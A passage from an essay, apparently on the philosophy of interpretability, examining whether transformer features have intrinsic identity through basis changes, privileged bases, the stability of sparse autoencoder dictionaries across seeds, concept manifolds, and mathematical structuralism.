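Whether a feature has a length of its own depends on how researchers use it. Yao and colleagues give the example of an earlier study of refusal, in which Arditi and colleagues computed one vector from a model's activations and used it in two experiments. The vector's length affected the result when they added it to the activations, but only its direction mattered when they removed that direction from the activations. Arditi and colleagues reported both experiments as evidence for a single refusal direction.

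| Property | Survives rotation | Survives rotation with uniform rescaling | Survives any invertible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | no | no | no |
| Length of a vector | yes | no | no |
| Angle between two vectors | yes | yes | no |
| Whether several vectors lie in one plane | yes | yes | yes |
| Result of reading a vector with its weights | yes | yes | yes |

Coordinates also affect what an SAE learns. Yao and colleagues show that we can convert a trained SAE to fit any invertible change of basis, so that every latent fires exactly as before. But the reconstruction errors keep their sizes only under rotation. Errors of (0.1,0) and (0,0.1) are equally large at first, but a stretch that doubles the first coordinate turns the former into (0.2,0), which makes its squared error four times as large. Training a new SAE on the stretched vectors may therefore produce a different dictionary.

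### Which changes a transformer allows

Real networks rule out some of these changes, and the algebra would matter little if they ruled out most. In Cain's experiments, the change came after the hidden layer's computation. If that computation ends with a nonlinear step, as it usually does, no earlier weights could have produced the stretched vectors, so Cain's twin is, strictly speaking, a network with an extra linear step.

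In a transformer's residual stream, normalisation is the main restriction on changes of basis. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it. A rotation preserves that size. Stretching the first axis by a factor of two doubles the size of (1,0) but leaves (0,1) unchanged, so no fixed adjustment to the later weights can compensate. Angles in the stream are therefore less arbitrary than Cain's results might suggest. Lengths are more arbitrary than angles because of a further freedom that Li and Shen (2026) describe in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. If we double every component's output to the stream, RMSNorm divides the factor out, so only relative lengths are meaningful.

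The whole network has to share one rotation, because every component adds its output to the same stream. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested this on a small, untrained transformer. The predicted next-token probabilities hardly changed when they applied the same random rotation everywhere, but changed considerably when they gave each weight matrix its own rotation.

Sweeney seems to contradict this, since he finds that RMSNorm models allow only signed permutations, which renumber the coordinates and flip their signs. The difference comes from the learned gains. After dividing by the size, most models multiply each coordinate by a number learned in training. Suppose that the gains are (2,1). If we rotate the stream by 90 degrees, gains of (1,2) do the same job. If we rotate it by 45 degrees, the same job requires the matrix

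$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a list of gains has no place to store the two entries of 0.5. Sweeney proves that only signed permutations are left if no two coordinates have the same gains at every normalisation in the network. He checked five public models and found no such pair.

Li and Shen first multiply the gains into the next weight matrix, where they have the same effect, and Gong and colleagues write RMSNorm without gains. Any rotation of the stream is then allowed, as Sweeney also acknowledges. So they all agree on the mathematics and disagree about whether the gains must remain a separate list. For the identity of features, it seems right to allow all rotations, because moving the gains changes neither the network's outputs nor the effect of any direction in the stream. But signed permutations alone are enough to show that a coordinate's number doesn't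 identify a feature. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one network may be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function.

Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Flipping one coordinate's sign would change that average, so with explicit gains we can renumber the coordinates but can only flip all their signs together. When Sweeney flipped individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the model's output scores changed by more than 100. The permitted changes moved the scores of seven other models by at most 0.00013. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by absorbing the averaging and the gains into neighbouring weights, which allows full rotations in these models too.

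Other parts of a transformer allow different changes of basis. An attention head decides which earlier tokens to draw on by multiplying a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. Any invertible change to the queries leaves the output the same if the keys undergo the compensating change, so Yao and colleagues conclude that we can't learn anything about what the model computes from the angles between query vectors. Many models also rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only rotations still allowed in these models are separate ones within each pair, though Yao and colleagues find that other kinds of change remain and still don't preserve angles. MLP neurons allow the fewest changes. A nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so we can renumber neurons but not blend them.

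| Part of the transformer | Changes that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, gains absorbed | One shared rotation or reflection, with uniform rescaling |
| Residual stream, explicit gains, RMSNorm | Renumbering and individual sign flips |
| Residual stream, explicit gains, LayerNorm | Renumbering and one flip of all signs together |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible change, or a smaller set with position-dependent rotation |
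| Values, which a head copies between tokens | Any invertible change |
| MLP neurons | Renumbering; in some designs also rescaling |
| Final state, as the output matrix reads it | Any invertible change |

The last row concerns the unembedding, the matrix $U$ that turns the final state $z$ into a score for every possible next token. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that for any invertible $G$, replacing $z$ by $Gz$ and $U$ by $UG^{-1}$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *All or None* (2024) restates earlier results that give a converse. If two models always give the same probabilities, have final states of equal dimension, and use all of those dimensions, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final states into the other's. So a model's predictions can fix its final states up to such a map, but not their angles or lengths.

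### Axes that training favours

A few coordinates of the residual stream take far larger values than the rest. This is surprising because any rotation of the stream gives an equally good network, so we might expect large features to spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They used kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. It is 3 for a bell curve, and the coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction roughly follow a bell curve. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They called a set of axes that stands out in this way a privileged basis.

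Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalisation and rounding errors, and suspected Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights in training. Adam makes the path of training depend on the axes, because it scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount, so a gradient of (1,0) gives a step proportional to (1,0). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and the step is proportional to (1,1), which is 1.41 times as long.

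Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the kurtosis ended more than 100 above that of a bell curve. With ordinary gradient descent, whose steps rotate along with the axes, it stayed close to the bell curve's value. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

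Adam thus makes some axes special, but this doesn't give features an intrinsic identity. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. The stream no longer had a privileged basis, and the models performed just as well. If we rotate a network after training, its outlier directions no longer line up with the axes but keep their effects. The old axes were special because of how training had treated them, which is a fact about the network's history. Even without the rotation, we identify "the axis with the largest outliers" by comparing it with other axes over many inputs.

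A direction can also be special because of what it does. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models and found that variation in the residual stream is organised around the direction of the token that the model currently predicts. Disrupting the high-variance directions most closely tied to that prediction changed the output at once, while disrupting the next group changed it only several tokens later. The predicted token's direction keeps its role however we rotate the network, because the unembedding rotates with it, but it has that role only because of its relation to the output.

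### The weights are definite all the same

A trained network is stored as a particular file, not as an abstract function, and the file contains (3,4) and not (−4,3). Those coordinates still depend on the choice of basis as well as on the network, just as a shipwreck's longitude is definite but depends as much on Greenwich as on the wreck. Yao and colleagues state the general principle that if a quantity changes when we rewrite a network without changing its function, it belongs to the way we wrote the network down and not to the model.

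The principle assumes that a model is what it computes, which the objector may deny. Two model files that compute the same function can still differ in ways that matter to engineers. Singh's transformers, for example, diverged as soon as Adam began to train them. *GaugeQuant* uses the free rotations to find coordinates in which storing a model with fewer bits does less damage. Coordinates also work as names within a family of models. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from a common base kept at least 96% of their coordinates in the same places.

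Coordinates are real properties of a file, and they affect what happens when somebody compresses the file or trains the model further, but they don't make a direction the French feature. French text produces different lists of numbers in the original network and its rotated twin, yet each list has the same effect on the output. If coordinates were essential to the feature, the twin would lack the French feature, even though it handles French exactly as the original does.

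Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, argues that some of a network's internal organisation is "not a fact about the model". Oskin trained 12-layer transformers from different seeds and aligned pairs of them using the directions that their unembeddings read. After alignment, those directions agreed fairly well, but the directions that represented concepts in the middle layers were about 90 degrees apart, as random directions would be. Oskin also drew a set of axes at random in advance and added a term to the training objective that favoured them. Seven of eight runs adopted those axes, with almost no loss of quality.

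Oskin's conclusion is too strong, because his networks are not the same network written in different bases. Rotating a whole network turns its concepts and its unembedding together, so a rotation couldn't line up two networks' unembeddings and leave their concepts 90 degrees apart. The angle between a concept and the directions that the unembedding reads is therefore a fact about each model, even if the random seed determined it.

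### Intrinsic to the network or to the feature

A perfect duplicate of a whole network would have the same angles between directions in its residual stream, and its weights would act on the French direction with the same result. By the duplication test, these facts are intrinsic to the network, just as having longer legs than arms is intrinsic to a body. They are not intrinsic to the French direction, because a duplicate of that direction alone, in a network with other weights, would have neither the angles nor the effects. So there may well be a fact about how a network represents French, even though features lack intrinsic identities, but that fact would involve more of the network than one vector.

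A direction has very few properties of its own. Any direction in the residual stream can be rotated into any other, so if a property is unchanged by every rotation and doesn't depend on anything else in the network, the French direction has it exactly when the Monday direction does. The rotation moves everything else as well, so the two directions still differ in their relations to the rest of the network.

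We can say slightly more about a direction if we keep the gains explicit. Signed permutations can turn (3,4) into (−4,3) but not into (5,0), so they preserve a direction's profile, meaning the sizes of its coordinates regardless of order. With thousands of coordinates, hardly any two directions would share a profile, so a profile could identify a direction. But it doesn't explain what makes that direction the French feature, since a direction with the same profile in a network with different weights might have nothing to do with French. The profile also depends on how the direction lies relative to the axes, which are not part of the direction.

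Neurons do better in one respect. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the network itself determines how a layer divides into neurons. It doesn't determine which neuron is number 212. All the neurons in a layer normally apply the same function, so they differ only in their incoming and outgoing weights, and swapping two neurons along with those weights changes only the numbering.

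The useful facts for distinguishing one direction or neuron from another are therefore about how other parts of the network produce or read it. Those parts need not be features. The weights that read the French direction, for example, are not features, and they affect the later layers and, through them, the words the model produces.

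## Rival dictionaries for one network

A change of basis rewrites all of a network's directions together, so it doesn't affect how an activation vector divides into features. Two researchers who use the same coordinates may still disagree about that division, and often do when each trains an SAE on the same activation vectors, because their dictionaries can have different entries. If both dictionaries are equally correct, the researchers are like Ernie and Johnny, whose equally good accounts of number identified 3 with different sets.

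### One true list of features

According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network computes by combining simple features, each with its own direction and meaning, and a long enough list of them would describe the whole computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) connects this idea with the safety hope that someone who had the list could check, for example, that a model will never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

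Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a precise version of the hypothesis. They assume that a model's vector for any text $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Each $a_i$ is a direction, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that text. The number of features, $M$, can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but each text has at most $K$ features. The directions must also differ enough for us to work out the strengths from the vector.

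From this assumption, Peng and colleagues prove, with computer-checked proofs, that the dictionary is unique. No other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active features per text. A smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many active features for some texts, and a dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the original one in a different order. They give the example of somebody who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree beside a pavement. One word for the combination would save effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word and another for "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient.

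The proof requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, in widely varying strengths. Features that exclude each other don't meet this condition, although their dictionary might be unique for some other reason. The theorem also doesn't show that any network has atomic features. Peng and colleagues admit that one could instead treat the variety of SAE dictionaries as evidence against their assumption.

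Peng and colleagues answer that real SAEs are too small to contain all the features. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with $m$ latents recovers every feature that is common enough compared with all the features beyond the $m$ most common. Larger SAEs should therefore recover more of the same list of features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

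- **Size.** In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had matches in every larger SAE.
- **Data.** SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, gave at most 15%.
- **General and specific features.** Large SAEs should contain both a general feature and its special cases. On three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and species), the average recovery at every level was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

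In the test on word beginnings, a small SAE had a latent for words beginning with "a". In medium-sized SAEs, latents for "ab", "ap" and so on activated on many of those words instead, but the general latent returned in the largest SAE. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest one, the general latent no longer disappeared. A tight limit on active latents may therefore have caused much of the apparent splitting.

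These results are hard to explain if SAE features are arbitrary. But only about 2,900 directions from the SAEs with 4,096 latents persist, equal to roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. The results support a common core of frequent features but don't settle whether most of the dictionary's other features are arbitrary. Peng and colleagues also say that the residual stream, where most of the disputed results come from, still needs to be tested.

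### Same data, different seeds

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two dictionaries first have to decide which latents correspond. Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm that pairs latents one to one and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires, and once on the decoder columns, which are the directions the latents add. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

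Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, and the two shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, the share was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That percentage fell slowly as they added seeds, and the trend suggested that it would level off above zero.

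Many of the unshared latents seem meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its firing well. Its nearest partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, and the average cosine between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the country-name latent.

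Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 10% in at most 5%.

| | Paulo and Belrose, largest model | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
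| Activation vectors | Output of an MLP | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What counts as a match | Same partner and cosine of at least 0.7, for both encoder and decoder | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any latent |
| Result | 30% shared | Average reappearance of 0.75 |

One result is a share and the other a probability, but they measure much the same thing. If the latents of one SAE reappear with an average probability of 0.75, we should expect about 75% of them to have a match in any other SAE. The difference between the results must therefore come from the models, the SAEs and the rules for matching, so the results don't contradict each other. Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder, which makes a match easier. They also used smaller dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose found overlap more. One-to-one pairing matters little, since both groups tried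 the alternative and got nearly the same matches. Because so much else differs between the studies, we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

The amount of training data also affects how far dictionaries agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activation vectors from the model Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million vectors, an SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the full one, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict rule. With 50 million, 29% matched. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may therefore disappear with more training, but probably not all of it, since about 8% of the latents remained unstable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion vectors.

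A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard of sameness, since it allows two directions to be 46 degrees apart. That is still far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. But the rule can't be an identity condition. If one feature is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, the first must be the same as the third. The cosine rule doesn't guarantee this, because (1,0) matches (0.71, 0.71), which matches (0,1), although (1,0) and (0,1) are perpendicular. The rule measures how similar two directions are, and the researcher decides how similar they must be to count as a match.

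The unstable latents in GPT-2 also mattered less than the stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and more of them responded to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, and removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. An average could hide a few rare latents that matter a great deal for particular texts, but most of what these SAEs capture seems to be in the latents they share.

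### Small dictionaries and large ones

Even if every seed gave the same result, researchers would still have to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. In a procedure they call stitching, they added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the latent added information the smaller SAE lacked, and rose if it repeated information the smaller SAE already had. They found many latents of both kinds.

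The latents that reduced the error show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, but not that every SAE must be. Peng and colleagues would expect the same result, since on their theory a small SAE finds only the most common features.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of an existing one, treating each column as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" broke a latent for Einstein into parts that stood for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This suggests that the latent is composite, but it doesn't show that the network itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts, because we can write any vector as a sum of others in many ways. Better evidence is that the parts resembled latents that smaller SAEs had learned directly from the network's activations.

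Leask and colleagues also describe how a larger dictionary might be less faithful to the network. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, and use one at a time, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because it uses fewer latents at a time.

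This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, by which no dictionary can use fewer active features than the true one, because the theorem requires strengths to vary. Let (1,0) stand for blue and (0,1) for square. If every blue square produces exactly (1,1), one latent in that direction can replace two. If some produce (1,3) and others (2,1), each ratio needs its own latent, and no finite number of latents can cover every ratio. We can therefore find evidence for the six-entry dictionary by measuring whether the strengths of colour and shape vary independently in the network. If they don't, the six-entry dictionary is shorter and the nine-entry one is sparser, and we can't determine from the activation vectors whether length or sparsity matters more. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

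### Two axes and a circle

Sparsity can settle which directions are correct for some data but not for others. Imagine activation vectors with two coordinates and an SAE with two perpendicular directions, whose strengths may be positive or negative. (An ordinary SAE allows only positive strengths, so it would also need the two opposite directions.)

Suppose that every activation vector lies on one of the two axes, as (1,0) and (0,1) do. An SAE whose directions lie along the axes describes (1,0) with one latent of strength 1. If we turn its directions by 45 degrees, it needs two:

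$$(1,0) = 0.71\times(0.71,\,0.71) + 0.71\times(0.71,\,-0.71)$$

The total strength rises from 1 to 1.41. Smaller turns also cost more than no turn at all, so the penalty favours the axes.

Now suppose that the vectors lie evenly around a circle, as they might if they represented the hue of a colour. Each vector has the form $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and the average total strength is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\big(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|\big)\,d\theta = \frac{4}{\pi} \approx 1.27$$

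If we turn the two directions by any angle, every vector's position relative to them shifts by that angle, but the average over the whole circle stays the same. Every such pair also reconstructs the vectors perfectly, and the seed alone determines which pair the SAE learns. A larger dictionary could use twelve directions, each covering a short stretch of the circle, but turning all twelve by ten degrees would give an equally good dictionary.

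*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports shapes like this in Llama 3.1 8B. The activation vectors for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running in a circle. The paper calls these shapes concept manifolds. A manifold is a curve or surface that looks flat from close up. The shapes also affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation vector from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

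The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on this model broke the manifolds into pieces. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features, since several sets of directions can describe the same shape equally well. In real networks, one set may describe it somewhat better than the others. For example, a dictionary with one direction for each of the seven days of the week could describe any day with a single latent.

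If no pair of directions in the plane is special, a natural response is to treat the whole plane as the feature. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed SAEs that do this, which they call block-sparse featurizers. These learn groups of directions and limit the number of active groups, not the number of active directions. If $D$ contains the directions in a group and $z$ gives a point's position along them, then for any rotation $Q$

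$$zD = (zQ^\top)(QD)$$

The right-hand side describes the same point using different directions and strengths. The limit on active groups depends only on the length of $z$, which rotation preserves, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of directions over another. Fel and colleagues conclude that the unit is "the subspace itself".

They tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes. Their featurizers recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. In the vision model DINOv3, most of the concepts they found had two to four dimensions.

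Treating planes as features doesn't remove every ambiguity, because researchers still have to decide which directions belong together. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained ten featurizers from different seeds on artificial data with 128 known features. The groups were mostly consistent, and every feature fell into a single group for at least one seed. For other seeds, some of the curved features split between two groups, which usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. Splits still occurred when the number of groups equalled the number of features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also makes the general point that giving a concept room in one group doesn't ensure that training will gather it there. Jerpelea and Ananthram could call a split a mistake because they had made the data themselves, but nobody has a list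 of the correct features for a real network.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that unstable latents in GPT-2 often come from different choices of direction within a shared subspace. They built artificial data with 80 unrelated features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the unrelated features almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 itself, a simple classifier trained to identify one SAE's unstable directions worked nearly as well on another's, so the unstable latents seem to occupy a common region. But that region's effective dimension is around 60% of the whole stream's, and any two subspaces of that size must overlap considerably. GPT-2's unstable latents may be much less orderly than rotated pairs of directions in a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explanation covers all of them.

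Peng and colleagues reply that manifolds are compatible with atomic features, since a curve can appear just because certain features tend to fire together. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced the shapes for dates and colour codes. Some manifolds may arise this way. But if the vectors lie evenly around a circle, a rotated set of features would produce them too, so choosing one set over another would require evidence other than the vectors.

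### Are the dictionaries equally good?

Benacerraf's argument needs equally good rivals. Ernie's and Johnny's accounts were equally good, but two SAEs may not be. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of SAE training, solutions that no small change would improve. A local optimum may still be worse than some very different solution. If one dictionary were better than all the others, the rest would be failed attempts to find it.

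*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, accepts that different dictionaries can be equally accurate and equally sparse. But this doesn't establish that the best dictionaries differ. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but their proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features. For a network with circular manifolds, that assumption is the point in dispute, and more data can't settle it.

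There is some evidence that dictionaries differ in quality. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many SAEs and built new dictionaries from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activation vectors about as well as an ordinary SAE. Dictionaries made from the features that reappeared least often did much worse.

The usual tests of a dictionary may be too easy to pass, which is a more serious problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

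They then trained SAEs on real language models with some parts held at or near their random starting values. In one version, for example, the directions in the dictionary were random and never changed. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of latents predict their firing | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single latents detect known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
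| How precisely latents allow researchers to change one fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Two dictionaries of random directions would have almost nothing in common, yet both could do well on these tests. Plausible labels don't show that a dictionary is correct either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and some latents still received descriptions that predicted their firing well. Because a dictionary can pass the current tests without capturing anything the network has learned, the fact that many dictionaries pass is weak evidence that many are correct.

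The obvious remedy is to add conditions, such as requiring a feature to reappear across seeds. Stable latents were common in the trained GPT-2 but largely absent from the random one, so stability seems to depend on something that the network learned. But stability can't be sufficient for correctness, because a method's own rules may make it give the same answer every time. Everyone who follows von Neumann's rule gets the same set for 3, which doesn't show that 3 is that set. Similarly, an older type of SAE that penalises total activation strength was much more stable on GPT-2 than the type used in the main experiment, with 81% of latents reappearing almost always instead of 52%, but it explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%.

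In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose five conditions on a whole dictionary. Each concept should have only one latent, each latent should stand for only one concept, no concept should be missing, no latent should go unused, and only a few latents should be active at once. These conditions would exclude many existing dictionaries. But Zhang and Wang derive them from what people need in an explanation, and acknowledge that they apply to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. A dictionary with a latent for "dog" and one with separate latents for "greyhound" and "poodle" could therefore both satisfy all five. A dictionary that is easier to use isn't necessarily a more accurate account of what is in the network, just as the advantages of von Neumann's sets don't show that numbers are those sets.

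Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, look for conditions that would make the answer nearly unique. They note that even a fixed dictionary may not settle which features are present. For example, a dictionary containing (1,0), (0,1) and the diagonal between them can describe (2,3) with or without (1,0), using two latents either way. If the only limit is on the number of active latents, whether (1,0) is present depends on the encoder. They prove that the ambiguity nearly disappears if the reconstruction is good, the data are plentiful, features occur in varied combinations, and features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions. They also changed the SAE's design, for instance by allowing negative strengths, and their versions were more accurate and more stable. By "identifiable" they mean only that separate training runs agree.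 As they point out, such agreement is a prerequisite for finding a network's true concepts, so it can't show by itself that anyone has found them.

### What the dictionaries disagree about

When two SAEs use different pairs of directions for hue, their dictionaries differ on which entry is the hue feature, but both pairs lie in the same plane. Ernie and Johnny have no such shared object. They agree only about the arithmetic and the order of the numbers, and there is no third set that both could accept as 3. The plane is in the network's activation space, and it counts as a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition, which includes any subspace. We can therefore say that the hue feature is the plane without choosing arbitrarily between the two dictionaries. The plane's coordinates still depend on the basis, as any direction's do.

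Dictionaries can also agree about when a feature is present and disagree about its direction. Peng and colleagues show that this happens when one feature never occurs without another. Suppose that (1,0) stands for pets and (0,1) for dogs, and that a text about dogs always has both features. A text with the vector (2,1) then has two units of "pet" and one of "dog". But we can also write

$$(2,1) = 3\times(1,0) + 1\times(-1,1)$$

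On this description the direction for dogs is (−1,1). Both dictionaries have the same number of latents, including a "dog" latent that fires on the same texts. Whether the dog feature is (0,1) therefore depends on which dictionary we use, much as whether 3 belongs to 17 depends on which sets we use for the numbers. The dictionaries agree on which texts have the dog feature, so that question is more like whether 17 is prime.

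Many entries don't seem to have rivals. Ernie and Johnny also agree that 1 is {∅}, but only because both fathers happened to start there. Somebody else could start with a different set, so their agreement is no evidence that 1 is {∅}. The agreement between SAEs is more informative, because different seeds could have led to entirely different dictionaries, yet about half of the latents in GPT-2 reappeared almost every time. For those latents, changing the seed doesn't produce the rival assignments that Benacerraf's argument requires. All 96 SAEs shared one design and one way of enforcing sparsity, so another training method might still produce rivals.

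The argument's last premise, that nothing else favours one assignment over the others, is less plausible for dictionaries than for numbers. Standard SAE training uses only the activation vectors at one place in the network, so what later layers do with those vectors could still favour one dictionary. Two pairs of directions may describe a circle equally well, but if the next layer reads hue along only one pair, that is a reason to prefer it. If the later layers treat all directions in the plane alike, however, there is still no reason to prefer either pair, and there is probably no fact about which direction is the hue feature.

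## Identity by position among other features

Ernie's 3 and Johnny's 3 are different sets, but both come after 2 and before 4. Structuralists hold that being 3 is just having this place. Similarly, a feature's place among the other features might make it the Monday feature, even if neither a list of coordinates nor a dictionary entry does.

### Places and what fills them

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Structuralism* defines a system as a collection of objects with certain relations between them, and a structure as the form that similar systems share. Ernie's sets, Johnny's sets and the Arabic numerals are three systems with one structure. The mathematician David Hilbert took the same attitude to geometry, saying that one should be able to replace "points, straight lines, and planes" with "tables, chairs, and beer mugs", as long as those objects satisfied the axioms.

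Structuralists disagree about whether the places in a structure are objects. "The vice president used to be a senator" is about a person, while "the vice president presides over the Senate" is about an office. Stewart Shapiro holds that number words name places, much as the second sentence names an office, and that these places exist whether or not anything fills them. On this view, "3 = {{{∅}}}" means that {{{∅}}} fills the third place in Johnny's series, not that the two are identical, so Ernie can agree with it. Michael Resnik also takes numbers to be positions in a pattern, but he deliberately gives no rule for when two patterns are the same, and so does not treat the patterns themselves as objects.

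Other structuralists do without such objects. Benacerraf denied that numbers are objects, and Geoffrey Hellman worked out how arithmetic could be true anyway. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* explains, Hellman reads "2 + 3 = 5" as a claim about every possible system $M$ that obeys the laws of arithmetic:

$$\text{Necessarily, for every such } M:\quad 2_M +_M 3_M = 5_M$$

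Here $2_M$ is whatever plays the role of 2 in $M$. If no such system were possible, the claim would be vacuously true, and so would "2 + 3 = 6". Hellman therefore also assumes that such a system is possible.

Burgess, in *Parsons and the Structuralist View*, calls Shapiro's kind of structuralism "mystical" and Hellman's kind "hard-headed", and argues that mathematical practice gives no grounds for choosing between them. If a physics student proposed that numbers have mass, both sides would reject the idea, Shapiro's because numbers are massless and Hellman's because there are no numbers.

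Applied to features, the two views would differ mainly over what exists. On Shapiro's view, the Monday feature would be an office that different directions fill in different networks. Researchers who report the same feature in two networks would be literally right, because one office would have two holders. On Hellman's view, there would be only the two directions, and "The Monday feature is next to the Tuesday feature" would be a general claim about every network that has suitably arranged directions. Neither view makes the Monday feature identical to any particular direction.

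Features also differ from numbers in what can fill their places. Any object can be third in a series, but only something inside a network can be that network's Monday feature. This makes Hellman's view easier to hold for features than for numbers, because researchers can examine actual networks and don't have to assume that suitable systems are possible.

### Two square roots of −1

Each natural number has a unique place. Only one number comes first, only one comes immediately after it, and so on. In some other structures, not every element has a unique place, and this causes the best-known difficulty for structuralism.

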